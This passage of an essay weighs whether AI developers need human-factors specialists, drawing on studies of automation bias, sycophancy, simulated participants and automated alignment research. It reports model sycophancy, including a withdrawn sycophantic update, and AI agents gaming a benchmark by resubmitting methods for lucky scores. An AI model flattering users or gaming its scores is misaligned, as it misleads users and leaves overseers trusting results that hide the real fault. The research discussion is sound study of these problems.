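Companies have understandable reasons for keeping outsiders away, including security, trade secrets and user privacy. A researcher could instead write a test for the company to run on an unreleased model. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on what the researcher may publish, since otherwise the company could suppress an embarrassing result. Companies could also keep withdrawn versions available for controlled experiments. A model known to flatter people would be valuable for testing warnings and interfaces,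 provided that researchers told participants about the flattery afterwards and participants did not rely on the model's advice for real decisions.

Much of the research does not need access to developers' private data or models. The studies of raters' preferences and reward models described earlier used public data and public models, and the greenhouse-gas experiment used invented suggestions. Such work can show how people respond to a given kind of error, but not how often the next model will make it. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can find that out before release.

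Researchers who work inside the company get the access they need but are less independent. As a Google employee, Beede could visit the Thai clinics, change the procedure and publish the findings. But readers have to trust that Google would have allowed publication if the results had been worse.

### Two names for related problems

Developers worry about sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user too readily, while human-factors researchers worry about automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine's output. Both can occur in the same conversation, as when a user mentions a hunch, the model agrees because the user mentioned it, and the user then treats the agreement as independent confirmation.

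Researchers who study only the model or only its users will miss part of the harm from sycophancy. Suppose 30 users each have a wrong hunch. The model contradicts 27 of them if they keep the hunch to themselves, but only 18 if they mention it. Two-thirds of the users it contradicts change their minds, so sycophancy reduces the number who end up with the right answer from 18 to 12. A test of the model alone would find the fall from 27 to 18, and a study of users alone would find that two-thirds change their minds when contradicted. Researchers need both results to discover that six people kept a wrong belief because the model was too agreeable.

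The separate vocabularies also make it harder to find earlier work. A developer who searches for "sycophancy" is unlikely to find experiments on pilots and false fire warnings. Mitchell and colleagues note that programmers who write about the tedium of supervising agents often propose sensible remedies but rarely draw on existing research. They describe poor oversight in machine-learning terms as a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Here, training exploits the tiredness of the person giving approval. Developers who already look for flaws in their automatic graders might take that description more seriously than a warning about complacency.

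A shared glossary would be an easy start, but the team that chose "groundedness" found that agreeing on a word does not settle what to do about it. Joint experiments would force both professions to be more precise. Researchers and developers could randomly assign users to mention their hunch or withhold it, and to receive either the model's own reply or one that corrects every mistake. Developers would learn how much of the harm a less sycophantic model could prevent, and human-factors researchers would learn how many people keep a wrong answer even after a good correction.

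## The argument that AI developers need human-factors specialists

To overcome these obstacles, AI companies would have to spend money and time and give up some control over their release dates. The argument for doing so has five premises.

| Premise | Strength of the evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| People's errors with AI are systematic enough to predict | Strong for direction in familiar conditions, weak for size | Specialists forecast errors on new tasks no better than chance |
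| The errors affect what models learn and how people use them | Strong for use, moderate for training | Correcting raters' biases changes nothing in the trained model, and users' errors rarely alter results |
| Warnings and late interface changes do not remove the errors | Strong for warnings, moderate for interfaces | A late change lifts the correction rate to what people achieve unaided, without making them reject right answers |
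| Specialists can find and test the errors in ways most machine-learning teams cannot | Moderate for the knowledge, weak for the profession | Developers with a short course find as many problems as specialists |
| Joint work yields more than the alternatives for its cost | Weak | Teams that spend the same money differently do as well |

The case for hiring human-factors specialists depends on the last two rows of the table, where the evidence is weakest. Someone could accept that people make predictable errors, that the errors matter and that warnings do not prevent them, and still doubt that a company should hire a specialist.

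### Whether the errors are predictable and lasting

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. Anyone familiar with automation bias would have predicted a fall in accuracy, though probably not such a large one.

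Medical students made the opposite error. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had 186 students diagnose three ambiguous cases and then read an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT. The students changed only about 16% of their diagnoses. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. They had already committed to an answer, and each case contained signs of both diagnoses, which may explain their reluctance.

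The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so "people trust AI too much" is a poor general rule. Human-factors specialists would need to predict which error a particular design will produce. Researchers could test whether they can by having them write down forecasts before experiments on unfamiliar tasks.

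Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that even users' predictable errors may fade as people learn when to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete, so products redesigned around those errors will soon be out of date. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also cite research in which better reasoning made agents more prone to invent or misuse software tools, so users may have to learn to spot new kinds of error as models improve.

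People also need feedback to adapt. If an assistant gets 2% of answers wrong and its user notices only one error in ten, the user sees one failure in every 500 answers and may reasonably stop checking. People could adapt well where mistakes are obvious, as when code crashes, but hardly at all where they stay hidden, as in a wrong summary of a contract. The results for experienced radiologists don't show whether people adapt to AI, because their experience was with mammograms. A better test would be to plant errors in the same people's work every few months for two years. If their correction rate rose and stayed high after model updates, developers could rely on users to overcome much of the problem with experience.

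### Whether findings from cockpits carry over

Some human-factors researchers doubt that their field's laboratory findings apply even to control rooms, let alone to chatbots. The dispute concerns the "lumberjack effect": the more of a task a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the effect, which their earlier analysis of 18 studies supported. They concede that the analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

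Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied expert operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and found no support for the lumberjack effect. On their measure, situation awareness even improved with more automation.

Wickens and colleagues object that this study did not test a failure of the automation. A valve in the plant did not close, but the software that guided the operators through their procedures kept working. The awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. The study had eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings of how far they had lost touch with the process did fit the lumberjack effect.

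These are good objections to the study, but they do not supply the missing evidence. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the evidence on complex work "ambiguous". Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). In another reply to a colleague, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they ask why their field's design guidance "seems wedded to a model of questionable predictive value".

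Language models are even further from the original experiments. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that they can advise in many fields and that their fluent explanations make the advice more credible. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) favours involving human-factors professionals throughout a system's life, but accepts that their engineering methods must change for AI.

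The best reply is that researchers no longer have to extrapolate from studies of cockpits. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, gave 1,648 people six classic decision problems through a chatbot. Participants showed the framing effect, in which the wording of the options changes people's choices, and status quo bias, a preference for whatever is presented as the current arrangement. Some of these effects grew after a demanding conversation in which participants had to compare performers whose fees and ratings were defined in terms of one another. The experiment shows that these biases persist when people make decisions through a chatbot, but it doesn't measure how much people trust a model's advice, because the chatbot presented choices without recommending one.

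Likely errors and methods for testing for them therefore carry over better than exact figures or design rules. The objection is fair when a specialist offers a chatbot developer rules from aviation without testing them.

### Whether better models make human error irrelevant

The radiologists' results leave little doubt that errors of judgment affect how people use AI, but the evidence that they affect its training is less direct. User feedback was only one of several possible causes of the sycophancy in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. Human ratings may also become less important, since Mitchell and colleagues note a shift toward AI raters and models that learn from their own outputs.

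A bolder objection is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. On these cases, the physicians' involvement seems to have made the result worse, and models have improved greatly since.

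Overseers can do more harm than good. Suppose they correct half of a system's errors but change 1% of its right answers to wrong ones. If every mistake is equally harmful, they help only when the system is wrong more than about 2% of the time, because 0.5 × 2% is about the same as 0.01 × 98%. Below that error rate, an employer should remove them or have them check only decisions where errors would be especially serious. To find the threshold, the employer needs to know how often overseers correct errors and how often they introduce them, which requires a study of the overseers.

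Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the advances this objection assumes, and that laws and safety frameworks already require oversight. They add that an agent flexible enough to serve many users will sometimes fail because those users' needs conflict. The legal point is the weakest, since lawmakers could drop a requirement that no longer helped.

Another problem is that developers use human judgments to align the models. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* divides alignment into defining human values, gathering data about them, and finding algorithms that learn from the data. Irving and Askell regard the first two as problems about people. Developers can't rely on alignment to make human error irrelevant if that error has distorted the alignment data.

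### Whether warnings and better tools are enough

The medical students who saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% for those who saw no notice. This is weaker evidence against warnings than it looks, because the students already gave the advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it further. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports on a research review that also found warning labels may be a weak safeguard.

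People trained to use AI can also still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

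The strongest argument for better tools is that people accept wrong answers because checking is hard work, which a good tool can reduce. This argument does not depend on defending warning labels. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. A link that opens a contract at the relevant clause might make checking that easy, but a paragraph of plausible reasoning probably would not. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer more when answers are harder to verify.

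Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They consider better tools necessary but argue that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session or make up for an overseer who does not understand the work. Timing also matters, because a developer can add links to clauses shortly before launch only if the system already records where its answers came from, and that may depend on a design decision made months earlier.

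Hardly any safeguard removes every error, so it is easier to show that late changes leave some errors than to show that human-factors work should start early. Starting early is justified only if late changes leave enough errors that early work would have prevented. Testing this would require comparing similar products that brought in human-factors work at different stages.

### Whether the knowledge requires the profession

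AI developers may need human-factors knowledge without needing to employ human-factors researchers. The case that they need the knowledge is fairly good. OpenAI described the testers who had doubts about its sycophantic update as "experienced model designers", but they had no measurement to weigh against the favourable user ratings.

The case for human-factors specialists in particular is weaker. When Irving and Askell argued that a background in machine learning was not enough, they called for specialists in experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, and also mentioned neuroscience and law. They did not list human factors. The field's concepts can also be useful without a human operator to study. *Trusting the Tool* examined whether a language model that looks for security flaws relied too much on a code scanner's assurances. One remedy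 it tested was a version of cognitive forcing in which the model had to commit to an answer first.

Developers could try to learn the human-factors methods they need. The basic experiments with planted errors are not hard to understand, and an engineer who knows how the model fails may choose more realistic errors than a newcomer would. OpenAI's staff began adding sycophancy tests after a failed update, which suggests that developers can learn from such mistakes.

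Supporters of the argument reply that OpenAI learned this only after the release. Specialists are supposed to know what to look for beforehand, and they have practice studying workloads, interruptions and other conditions that testing the model alone cannot reveal. This is plausible, but it describes what specialists are trained to do without showing that they do it better.

A company could test whether it needs human-factors specialists by collecting 30 interface designs, half of which are known to mislead users. Human-factors specialists, experimental psychologists and engineers who had taken a one-week course would each try to identify the misleading designs and explain the problem. If the engineers found as many problems as the specialists, with no more false alarms, the company could offer the course more widely instead of hiring specialists. If the psychologists matched the specialists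 and both beat the engineers, the company would need people trained in research on human behaviour, but not necessarily human-factors specialists.

### Whether AI agents can do the repairs

Developers might not need to learn the work if AI can do it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. In the study, AI agents tried to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and invented facts. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the score to plan its next attempt. The agents reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

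The researchers also collected ideas on seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. Each human idea got one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. The total costs were also closer than the hourly rates. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150, but five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one person working the maximum of eight hours. The agents' figure excludes the computing needed to train the models.

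Even so, the experiment weakens the case for hiring human-factors specialists to reduce sycophancy that developers can already measure. Nearly all (98%) of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, with no new human ratings. The approach may also work on much stronger models. In a separate trial, an agent improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

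The agents needed benchmarks to measure their success, and people chose or built those benchmarks. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have no target when a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it. In April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so agents could have improved its test scores without fixing the problem.

A benchmark can also miss part of the problem. The agents' sycophancy tests measured whether a model gave in to a user's stated belief, not whether the user ended up with a correct belief. When the researchers required more novel methods, the winning method for sycophancy did at least as well on the benchmarks but worse in a separate audit with longer conversations. The researchers also caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

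Good measurements become more valuable as AI systems become easier to fix, because agents can quickly improve whatever a benchmark measures, including the wrong thing. Human-factors researchers could concentrate on discovering how users are misled and turning those failures into tests, and leave much of the search for training methods to agents.

### Whether language models can replace human participants

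Agents could take over that work too if language models could predict how people would behave. A study in *Nature* led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, as described by the Australian university QUT, suggests that models such as GPT-4 can predict the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. Pilli and Nallur's models reproduced their participants' biases and the effect of a demanding conversation on those biases, although accuracy varied between problems.

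Predicting whether people rely on AI appropriately is harder. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that models can recover the direction of some effects but have more trouble with their size and with interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Appropriate reliance involves an interaction because a design's effect on acceptance should depend on whether the AI is right. Predicting only a general fall in trust therefore doesn't show whether a design is good or bad.

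Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, made the most direct comparison between LLMs and human users. In the human experiment they used, people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The model with the smallest error in their main comparison missed the human rates of reliance by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It missed the differences between subject areas, such as mathematics and law, by 8.3 points. A prediction of no difference between subject areas would have missed by only 4.6 points, and they estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would have missed by about 3.5.

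They tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), and the strongest current models may do better. But newer models are not always better at imitating people, perhaps because they make fewer mistakes than people do. In Pilli and Nallur's study, GPT-4 models predicted people's choices more accurately than GPT-5 did.

Training a model on similar experiments does not reliably solve the problem. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tried to predict the results of two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination. In the part of the Swedish trial they kept for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related trials and surveys predicted changes of +45, +20, +8 and −5 points. Models trained on a pilot sample from the Swedish trial predicted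 1.6 to 2.8 points, close to the pilot's figure of 1.6, because they had learned to imitate the pilot, including its sampling error.

Simulating particular individuals has also had limited success. In the 19 studies reported in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng and colleagues, 2025), models given a person's answers to more than 500 questions produced new answers that correlated only weakly with that person's (0.20 on average). Simulations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who were testing a shopping agent. The simulations were least faithful for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a developer who relied on them could miss those users' problems.

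Simulated participants are still useful for exploration. They could reveal a confusing instruction before 200 people receive it, or suggest which of 20 designs to test first. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) separates such exploratory work from confirmatory research, which needs stronger assumptions or human data. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports that some methods of calibrating predictions recovered the effects of past headline tests, but that nobody can verify the necessary conditions for a new treatment. Developers can trust a simulation less as a design departs further from earlier ones, which is also when they most need to know how people will react.

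### Whether joint work is worth its cost

None of this shows that joint work is the best use of a company's money. *Revising human-systems engineering principles* calls for human-factors professionals throughout a system's life, but offers no data on whether products built that way do better. Successful projects that employed specialists are weak evidence, since a company that can afford specialists may also have better engineers and more patient managers.

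The value of human-factors specialists will depend heavily on the product. Suppose they spend 200 hours, at $150 an hour, on a medical system that makes 1,000 errors a year, and their changes raise the share of errors that staff catch from 20% to 50%. In the first year, staff would catch 300 more errors at a cost of $100 each, plus whatever the developers spent on the changes. That is cheap if the errors are wrong drug doses, but the same cost would be expensive for a system that makes poor film recommendations. If a few days of automated testing would have raised the share caught to 45%, the specialists would deserve credit for only 50 of the 300 errors, at $600 each.

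A large company could test the value of human-factors specialists by randomly assigning them to 20 of its product teams and giving 20 others the same money to spend as they liked, on better models, automated tests or staff training. After a year, independent testers would plant errors in each product and measure how often users correct them and how accurate users are when the AI is right. With so few teams, the company could reliably detect only a large difference, about 0.9 of the standard deviation between teams. A smaller benefit could still be worth the money, but several companies would have to pool their results to detect it.
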